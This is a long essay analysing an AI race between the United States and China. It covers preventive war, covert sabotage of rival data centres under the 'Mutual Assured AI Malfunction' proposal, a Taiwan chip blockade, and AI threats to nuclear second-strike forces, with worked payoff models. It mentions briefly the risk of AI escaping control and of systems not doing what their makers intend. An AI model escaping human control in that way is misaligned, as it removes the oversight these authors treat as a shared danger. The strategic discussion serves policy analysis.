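*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall, expresses more worry than the RAND study. The three risks of its title are being overtaken, setting off a war, and losing control of AI.

Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that preventive war will happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. They consider this complacency dangerous, though, because the same officials will underestimate the risk of an AI that escapes control. They add that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China striking a nuclear-armed state's data centres over activity that looks harmless.

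They then point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war over missiles that threatened to change the balance of power. They think a government might do the same if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The comparison supports only part of their argument. In 1962 the United States could photograph the missiles and state exactly what it wanted the Soviet Union to remove. Washington also chose a blockade over the air strike some advisers wanted. An intelligence explosion would happen inside computers, and the trailing state might have trouble saying what it wanted the leader to give up.

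*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also describes how mistakes could lead to war. Because AI is hard to observe, two governments may judge the balance of power very differently. One may enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has disabled its systems. Suppose, in the model, that the prize is worth 10, each side loses 0.5 in a war, whoever wins, and each government thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 5.5 from war, and no division of 10 can give 5.5 to both, so they could fight even if neither is declining.

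The incentive to attack early matters for plans to win the AI race first and make AI safe afterwards. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war while the lead grew. That assumption may well be right, given how destructive such a war would be. But China would have most to gain from attacking while the United States was building its lead.

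Rendall and his co-authors want Washington to work on AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem to be running. In the model, this would lower the probability Beijing assigns to a sudden shift. How much it would help depends on whether Chinese officials believed Washington's restraint was real, and American laboratories might cause the shift whatever Washington intended.

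### If Washington were the one behind

American analysts have begun to reason as a trailing state might. In August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes, a former official in the Obama White House, considers what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. He acknowledges that America is ahead but thinks a surprise breakthrough could change that, and mentions Chinese progress in robotics. He recommends an exercise on stopping China, and wants the government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes could prevent it from reaching AGI first.

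The United States could steal the Chinese system. Stokes argues that China's record of taking American intellectual property would justify this, though he admits that American intelligence agencies have not focused on foreign technological secrets for decades. The United States could also damage the system by infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that this "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He considers missile and bomb attacks, including strikes before China has AGI, the most dangerous option.

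Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify such steps. The 19 percent threshold is the model's answer to this question, but real agencies would find it far harder to answer. They would need to know what a Chinese laboratory had built, how fast it was improving and whether the result would change the balance of power. They would also have to choose targets and weapons, and judge whether a strike would lead to general war.

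Timing is a further difficulty, because the best moment to attack may come before anyone can show that an attack is necessary. A strike before China had AGI would rest on weak evidence. Once China had it, the evidence might be good, but copies of the weights could be in many places and bombing one data centre would achieve little.

Conventional munitions are enough to damage data centres, as Stokes notes in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. In March 2026 Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, and according to TechRadar the strikes knocked some American military systems offline. But those data centres were within easy range, in small countries without nuclear weapons, and the attack interrupted a service. Ending a national research programme spread over many sites is much harder.

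William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking Chinese data centres because of how China might one day use them would be the height of recklessness. TechRadar asks whether China could claim the same right to bomb American data centres, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI. The first question is hard for Stokes to answer. China is already in the position he asks Washington to imagine, so if being behind can justify a strike, Beijing has the stronger claim today.

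The Chinese state newspaper Global Times was angrier in *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, which compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warns that governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It calls the proposal a "preemptive strike", although Stokes describes a preventive one. The article also dwells on the think tank's links to government, noting that Kurt Campbell, who helped found it, later became the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, and suggests that such ideas could become official policy.

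Global Times has reason to make an American think tank look as threatening as it can, but its article is still useful evidence of how a contingency plan looks from the other side. Stokes is no longer in government and was writing about an unlikely case. Even so, a Chinese official who read the report could decide that the United States is more likely than he had thought to use force to keep its lead. That would make waiting less attractive to China, as in the example where the leading state attacks next year anyway.

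Another objection is that fears about AGI are unfounded. According to Azernews, the website Futurism wrote that AGI "remains a fantasy" and that these fears could be used to justify preparing for war. If AGI never came, a war to prevent it would be a disaster for no gain, so there is good reason to demand strong evidence. This is a weaker reason to think such a war won't happen, because governments act on what they believe, even if they are wrong.

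Frelinger and Mueller's advice to concentrate on withstanding the effects of advanced AI, including by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, would suit this case. In the model, this raises *p*₂. With *c* at 0.5, a state that has a 45 percent chance of winning today and could keep that chance at 39 percent next year would have no reason to fight. It would only have to limit how much its rival's AI reduced its chance of winning, which it could do without stopping the AI or having intelligence about the rival's laboratories.

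### An early move on Taiwan

China could slow American AI without striking the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI processors, including those that Nvidia designs. An invasion of Taiwan, or a blockade that stopped its exports, would cut off much of the supply that American laboratories need for their next data centres.

For a Chinese government that feared a permanent American lead, a war over Taiwan has some advantages over bombing data centres. The first attack would not be on American soil. The delay could also be longer, because a new advanced chip plant takes years to build and equip, and the model suggests that a preventive war is worthwhile only if it delays the rival by years. Beijing also claims Taiwan and wants it for reasons unrelated to AI, so slowing American AI would not have to justify the whole war. If the war were worth −20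 to Beijing on all other grounds, slowing American AI would only have to be worth more than 20 to make it worthwhile.

American chip controls may make an early attack slightly more attractive. If Beijing cannot buy the best chips from Taiwan's plants, it loses less when those plants stop working, while the United States still loses a great deal. The effect is limited because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad that runs on the same chips.

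The United States is also trying to depend less on Taiwan, and TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona. Once enough of the supply comes from elsewhere, a blockade will do less harm to American AI. That should make Taiwan safer in the long run, but for a few years it gives China the kind of shrinking opportunity that drives the commitment problem. A leading state that announced its plans long before the new factories were ready would make it more tempting for China to act during those years.

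But data centres that already had their chips could keep running after the loss of Taiwan. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China. If the American stock stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need four years to catch up. It would probably need longer, because other countries would restrict its supplies too and the United States would still produce some chips itself. Meanwhile, American researchers could keep improving their algorithms on the machines they had.

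The move therefore works worst when AGI is close, which is the situation that would alarm Beijing most. If AGI were a year away, the leader would probably already have the chips it needed. If AGI were ten years away, a long interruption in the chip supply might matter a great deal, but Beijing would also have time to build its own chip industry, which it is already doing at far less risk.

China could not count on taking the factories intact either. TSMC's plants need machines, spare parts and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and they need engineers willing to keep working. Foreign suppliers would stop deliveries, and fighting or sabotage could ruin the equipment. China would then have denied chips to its rival without gaining many for itself. Seizing the plants would also be one of the most difficult operations an armed force can attempt, and it would risk war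 with the United States and the loss of much of China's foreign trade. Such a war might convince Washington to put the AI laboratories under military direction and use the computers it already had to rush to build the system China wanted to prevent.

China's limits on H200 imports do not look like preparation for cutting off Taiwan's chip supply, because a government planning that would have good reason to stockpile chips first. But Beijing could change the limits quickly.

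*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the more modest claim that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war. This is easier to believe than a deliberate invasion to slow American AI. A crisis could begin over an election in Taipei or a collision at sea. Chinese officials who expected their position to be much worse in two years would have less reason to back down, and American officials would have to consider the supply of chips as well as the island.

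## Sabotage, and the threat of it, as a way to stop the leader

A trailing state could try to slow the leader by secretly damaging the leader's AI projects, or threatening to, instead of starting a war over Taiwan. Sabotage costs far less than war, the state can deny it, and a government with weak evidence can start small. In the model of early attack, a war had to delay the leader by years to be worthwhile. A cheap sabotage operation might be worthwhile if it gained a few months.

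Sabotage also suits states that lack the chips to make much use of a stolen model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects because, unlike China, it cannot compete in AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that great powers could use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They claim that this arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence fears that the rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so it would rather disable the project than wait. It probably could, because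 large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Every government can work this out about the others, so, the argument goes, none will dare to make an open bid for dominance.

The possible measures increase in severity. A state starts by spying on its rival's projects. It can then covertly interfere with them to make a model worse or delay it, and after that launch cyberattacks that are obvious to the victim. Physical strikes on data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, the state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

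The proposal includes several measures to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They would learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots, and would eventually allow inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance.

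The leader would find this last measure hard to accept, because agreeing would mean leaving its most valuable technology open to attack, while a trailing state has less to lose.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM takes its name from Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAD, a country can build a large arsenal without being attacked for it, because its rival threatens to retaliate only if the country uses the weapons. Under MAIM, the rival acts while the country is still building its AI.

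| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards a dangerous capability |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the capability exists |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Disables the AI project |
| What the responding state needs | Weapons that survive the attack | A way to reach the project in time |

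Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. These include an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. They find that these features are either missing or doubtful in MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that critics take the comparison with MAD too far. They say MAIM does not need weapons that survive an attack, because it does not rely on retaliation. It also does not require identifying the saboteur, they say, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent regardless of who might sabotage it. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

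That comparison has become less reassuring. Five months after its publication, the United States and Israel launched attacks on Iran that killed its supreme leader. The three countries had many other quarrels, so the war does not prove that sabotaging a weapons programme leads to a larger conflict. But it does show that the violence in a campaign to stop a dangerous technology may not stay limited, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

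Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful. Neither superpower had good reason to strike first because doing so would not let it escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to act first.

### When to act

A state that threatens sabotage must decide what would trigger it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that a state could do this. According to Mazarr, the RAND researchers saw no obvious point at which to attack and did not expect intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. They feared that each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". If a government had a 5 percent chance every three months of a false alarm serious enough to make it attack, the chance of at least one such attack over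 five years would be about 64 percent.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) examines how such mistakes might happen. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. The United States might also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms do not show up in satellite pictures of data centres. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials and many American developers. A state could also spread false information about its progress. Even successful spying could make matters worse, since an agent sent to check on a laboratory's progress looks much like one sent to steal its secrets.

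Wildeford and Delaney add that a leader could advance in steps too small to provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a usable line, which they call an intelligence recursion: AI research and development that runs without human involvement, rather than with AI helping people. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail to make the line clear, the trailing state can use mild sabotage to show the leader that it has crossed the line.

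The recursion is a much better trigger than a vague term like AGI, but it is easier to define than to observe. A laboratory could let AI do 95 percent of its research and keep a few people to approve the results. Its research would not be fully autonomous, but it might progress almost as fast as if it were. The American threat over cyberattacks is vague about how much damage is too much, but the damage would at least be visible. To tell whether the recursion had begun, a Chinese official would have to judge how a private company divided its work between people and machines.

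The time available is also in dispute. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years. A trailing state that needs three months to confirm what is happening and two more to act could stop a six-month recursion in time, but not a four-month one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that, at some stage of progress, outsiders can both detect a project and stop it before it produces AI smarter than humans.

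Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small advances, unevenly across fields. That would make a trigger even harder to choose, but it would make sabotage less necessary, because no single advance would let one country dominate the others. He acknowledges that leaders might still act rashly if they believed one would.

### Hidden and protected projects

Even a government that knows when to act may not be able to sabotage the leader's project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader could put data centres underground, spread training across many sites or conceal some of the work. Arnold notes that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service has a lot to watch.

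Hendrycks and Khoja consider a leader's efforts to protect its AI project from sabotage a problem for later. Advanced AI today needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Protecting the buildings, laboratories and hardware supply would take money and time away from research and slow the leader down. If the leader protected them anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

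The first part of this answer is persuasive as long as the largest models need the largest data centres. The second part is weaker, because a leader might protect its laboratories either because it wants to dominate the world or to keep criminals and foreign spies from stealing its models. A trailing state that treated every improvement in security as a hostile act would misjudge many careful developers.

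Arnold thinks that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have closer ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Leading Chinese companies reveal a lot through their open models. But if China took the lead and stopped releasing its best work, the United States might find it harder to threaten sabotage than China does today.

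### What a delay is worth

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that sabotage might achieve little even if it worked, because the leader could rebuild a damaged data centre or continue training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only has to prevent a bid for dominance for some years, until governments can agree on a system they can verify. A trailing state might want a shorter delay, perhaps just long enough to catch up.

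A simple formula shows what a government would have to weigh. If *s* is the chance of success, *m* the months of delay, *v* the value of each month, *i* the chance that the leader identifies the saboteur and *r* the cost of the leader's reprisal, the operation is worth

*s* × *m* × *v* − *i* × *r*.

The next table uses invented numbers and sets *v* first at 2 and then at 10.

| Operation | Months gained | Chance of success | Chance of being identified | Cost of reprisal | Worth if *v* = 2 | Worth if *v* = 10 |
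|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 3 | 50% | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Open cyberattack | 6 | 60% | 80% | 15 | −4.8 | 24 |
| Missile strike | 12 | 70% | 100% | 100 | −83.2 | −16 |

Only covert sabotage is worthwhile when a month is worth little. If the trailing state believes the leader is close to a decisive advantage, each month is worth more and the open cyberattack becomes the best choice. A missile strike breaks even when *v* is about 12 but is not the best choice until *v* exceeds about 18. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that strikes would probably be unnecessary, though it also shows how a frightened government could come to prefer them.

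A delay is worth more early in a race that is speeding up, although the formula treats every month as equally valuable. In the example where AI research doubles the leader's pace and the trailing state starts four months behind, sabotage that stopped the leader for six months at the beginning would put the trailing state two months ahead. If the same stoppage came a year later, the trailing state would still be ten months behind when the leader resumed work, and would then lose another month every month. Sabotage, like preventive war, is therefore most useful early, when the evidence for it is weakest.

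Delaney gives a rough probability for each step. He sees a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence.

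These estimates are one researcher's judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points cuts the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten lifts it to 39 percent. The original estimates also imply a 42 percent chance that attacks cause a six-month delay. That includes a 17 percent chance that China attacks successfully and Washington refuses to back down, the most dangerous of the three outcomes.

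### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drones attacked large data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. According to *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026), an AFP report published by ETV Bharat, Amazon says that drones directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close to a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

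Amazon groups its data centres into zones with separate power and cooling, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the country and disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size.

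In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Amazon sites in both countries were still offline. The March strikes may not be the only cause. In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but that is only Iran's account.

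These attacks show that drones can put a modern data centre out of use for months, and that backup sites in the same region may not help. They are much weaker evidence about whether a state could delay a national AI programme. Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions, and a laboratory could also move its work if it had enough chips elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory spreads a six-month training run over ten equal sites and permanently loses two at the start. It has 80 percent of its computing power left, so the run takes seven and a half months, a delay of six weeks. If it had used three equal sites and lost two, the run would take 18 months.

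Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment, and an American contractor told DefenseScoop that sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though some contractor data might have been affected. Iran was not trying to slow AI research. It was also already under attack, so it had less to fear from reprisals than China would have in peacetime.

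### Whether sabotage would stay short of war

The leader can try to deter sabotage just as the trailing state tries to deter the race. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The RAND researchers doubt the threat of sabotage for another reason. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

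In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates the danger. They argue that a state seeking superintelligence for itself alone is trying to gain total power over others, and that a rival that sabotages the project is defending itself. They admit that most people do not yet see it this way, but expect opinion to change as officials understand the stakes. They think escalation between rational states is unavoidable without some form of cooperation, and that a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. They favor MAIM because they think its agreed steps and regular talks would make escalation less likely.

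The American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons counts against the case for MAIM. Proponents of MAIM cite it to show that a vague threat can deter. If it does, it should also deter China from a serious cyberattack on American data centres, which MAIM requires China to be willing to carry out.

Secrecy also makes it harder to use sabotage as a warning. Sabotage appeals to a trailing state partly because the state can deny responsibility, but mild sabotage can warn the leader only if the leader understands who did it and why. A training run that fails for no clear reason looks like a technical fault. If the trailing state takes responsibility, it delivers its warning but loses its protection from reprisal.

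Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American laboratories while racing ahead with its own programme. It might be more willing to settle if China limited its own work in return. Sabotage is therefore more likely to provoke war when a trailing state uses it to overtake the leader than when it uses it to bring about a joint slowdown.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, so he also wants each to be able to withstand an attack. Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach.

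### When the prize outweighs the penalty

A threat of sabotage may fail because the leader has little to lose by ignoring it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues as arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would not hurt a determined leader enough to stop it from racing.

Suppose the leader values success at 100, stopping at 0, and having its project disabled by a rival at −10, for the wasted money. Racing is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 91 percent chance of working, and few secret operations are that reliable. If sabotage also led to wider hostilities that lowered the leader's result to −100, a 50 percent chance of it working would be enough to deter the leader, but the trailing state would have to be willing to accept those hostilities too.

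An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that the advantage of reaching AGI first is so great that the logic of nuclear deterrence no longer holds, and that each side has reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can act. In that case, a threat of sabotage could make the leader hurry, particularly if it expected to be safe from attack once it had finished. According to Mazarr, the RAND researchers also thought that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike altogether.

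Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state would race at all costs if it expected rivals to respond forcefully. They also say that sabotage does not have to stop all AI development to be useful. A rival could threaten to sabotage only the riskiest methods, above all the intelligence recursion.

This is their best reply, as the same numbers show. Suppose the leader can get 60 by developing AI more slowly, without a recursion, and nobody attacks it for doing so. A recursion still brings 100 if it succeeds and −10 if a rival disables it. The leader then does better avoiding the recursion if sabotage has more than about a 36 percent chance of working, well below the 91 percent needed to make it give up altogether. A trailing state is therefore much more likely to deter the leader if it leaves the leader a safer way to continue. But the leader must believe that its rival won't attack the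 slower programme as well.

### Games in which both sides sabotage

MAIM relies on each state attacking only if the other crosses a line. In the simplest of the games that Root builds for the United States and China, neither has a reason to wait for that. The game is a prisoner's dilemma played once, and these invented payoffs have the same structure:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
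| Country cooperates | 6 | 2 |
| Country sabotages | 7 | 3 |

A country that sabotages a cooperative rival receives 7 instead of 6, perhaps because it wins markets that the rival loses. If the rival is hostile, it receives 3 instead of 2, perhaps because damage to the rival's projects limits what the rival can do. Both countries therefore sabotage and receive 3 each. Deterrence fails here because a country that expects to be sabotaged whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

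Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons" made possible by AI. Suppose such a weapon raises the payoff of a country that sabotages a cooperative rival by 4, to 11, and lowers the rival's payoff by 4, to −2. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then better than cooperating with it by 5 instead of 1, and cooperating with a hostile rival is worse than sabotaging it by 5 instead of 1.

Playing the game repeatedly usually makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats in one round can expect punishment in later ones. Without wonder weapons, two countries can keep cooperating if each values the next round at least 25 percent as much as the present one and both would answer any cheating with permanent sabotage. With the weapons, the minimum rises to 62.5 percent.

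Root, however, finds that repetition makes competition worse. One possible reason is that a country that cheats might win so decisively that nobody could punish it. Suppose both countries value the next round at 90 percent of the present one. Permanent cooperation is then worth 60. Cheating is worth 38 if the rival can punish it, but 110 if it lets the cheater collect 11 in every later round. A country would therefore cheat if it saw more than about a 31 percent chance of winning for good. A trailing state that feared the leader could win this way could not rely on the leader's interest in future cooperation.

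When the countries can also strike pre-emptively, each has to consider whether the other might strike first. Suppose continued mutual sabotage is worth 3, striking first is worth −1 and being struck is worth −6. A country would strike if it thought the chance of its rival striking was above 44 percent. If a wonder weapon made being struck worth −16, a chance above 21 percent would be enough.

The only addition that favors cooperation is a danger that both countries share. Root includes risks that build up over time from the misuse of AI, its spread to others, and systems that do not do what their makers intend. These could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 100, and each country that chooses sabotage makes one more likely. Cooperation becomes the better choice once a country's own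 sabotage adds more than one percentage point to the risk in the game without wonder weapons, or more than five in the game with them. A trailing state that expects the leader's AI to bring such weapons would therefore need to see a much greater shared danger before it gave up sabotage.

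## Nuclear forces, first-strike incentives and the leader's precautions

The worst wonder weapon for Russia or China would be one that made its nuclear arsenal useless. Either country can tolerate a richer and better-armed United States as long as it has a second-strike force, meaning enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could take away the ability to retaliate: finding and destroying every weapon at once, cutting the links between leaders and launch crews, or shooting down whatever the other side fires back.

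### What AI might expose

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar works poorly under water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might detect one by combining faint evidence from sonar, instruments that sense a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and satellite radar that can sometimes detect a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "transparent ocean" for this possibility.

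Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, illustrate how quickly this might happen with a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years would then bring a century of progress. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines deploys, sensors would be 50 years more advanced than its designers could have expected them to be at the end of its service life. Navies order submarines decades in advance and cannot easily change their plans.

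Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide under netting, in tunnels and under bridges. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for these trucks, and it can be trained on the many pictures of launchers that China has paraded through Beijing. An attacker that narrowed the search area enough could destroy everything inside it with a few nuclear warheads, without knowing a truck's exact location.

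Some command bunkers are not hard to find, but they lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. The computer networks used for command are more exposed. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack could delay retaliation, which might give the attacker time to hit launchers and submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons could strike command posts and nuclear weapons unusually fast.

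Missile defence is the weakest of the threats today. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. Russia could launch hundreds, along with decoys. A trailing state worries about the system that AI might help the leader build later.

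### Fearon on the nuclear revolution

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He begins with Thomas Schelling's point from the 1960s that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by much stronger countries. Even if AGI made the United States many times richer, invading North Korea would be no safer.

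Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size and skill. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A poorer state can outbid a richer one if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either an attack that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming attack would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it on the real target. The leader could simulate the attack but could not tell whether the simulation was accurate. The rival also has many countermeasures, some of them cheap. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose where to send its launchers by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict.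 If it feared that the leader could find its submarines at sea, it could move them into a lake. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop the rival from smuggling small nuclear bombs into the leader's cities.

Edward Geist reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he expects that AI may make military deception more effective, acting as a "fog of war machine" that protects the side that is hiding.

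An attack would have to be extremely reliable to destroy a state's entire nuclear arsenal. Suppose a state has 300 warheads, and an attack destroys each one with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all of them is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. That leaves about a 26 percent chance that at least one survives, and one warhead can destroy a large part of a city.

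| Chance of destroying each warhead | At least one of 300 survives | At least one of 600 survives | At least one of 1,000 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 26% | 45% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 3% | 6% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent, but a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, which survive or are destroyed together. If the 300 warheads sit in 30 groups of ten, and the attack has a 0.999 probability of destroying each whole group, the chance that any warheads survive falls from 26 percent to 3 percent. If any do survive, however, at least ten do, rather than one or two. A single successful attack, such as a cyberattack that disabled the whole command system, could also stop many weapons at once.

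A single failure that affected every target would help the defender. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that decoys have fooled the attacker's sensors, and that if they have, the chance of destroying each warhead is 90 percent instead of 99.9. The chance that at least one warhead survives rises only from 26 to 33 percent, but if the sensors have been fooled, about 30 warheads survive. An attacker that trusted its estimate could be wrong about all its targets for the same reason.

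### The case that a large lead could break deterrence

The most detailed argument against Fearon comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable. The leader could then buy huge constellations of radar satellites to track launchers and submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

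Missile defence matters so much to his case because it allows for an imperfect first strike. If the strike destroys 99 percent of the warheads and the defence stops 90 percent of the rest, one warhead in a thousand gets through, the same as if the strike alone had destroyed 99.9 percent.

His longer essay also describes a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers normally sit in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. The attacker would only have to find a handful of submarines at sea and hit everything else quickly. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. This scenario is the most serious challenge to the calculation with 300 separate warheads, because many of the warheads would be in a few known places.

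The economic part of the argument is less convincing. Pimpale imagines that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and that AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, but he predicts that AI will make military hardware only ten times cheaper, which would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold cut is a lot. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for about 50 to 70 percent of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where he does have examples, such as a $100,000 navigation sensor with a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

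He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to break out once it had a large enough lead in AI. If China stayed seven months behind, it would have the AI that the United States started with long before the breakout was complete, and could then design its own decoys and missiles more cheaply. But if the lead compounded, China's countermeasures would fall further behind each year. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that nuclear weapons would give a trailing state time, but argues that without comparable AI it could not use that time well enough to stay safe.

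Fearon's argument is therefore stronger for an AI gap like today's. It depends on the defender having time to respond, and he allows that AGI could weaken a nuclear force that did not change. Even then, he doubts that any leader would calmly plan a first strike. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

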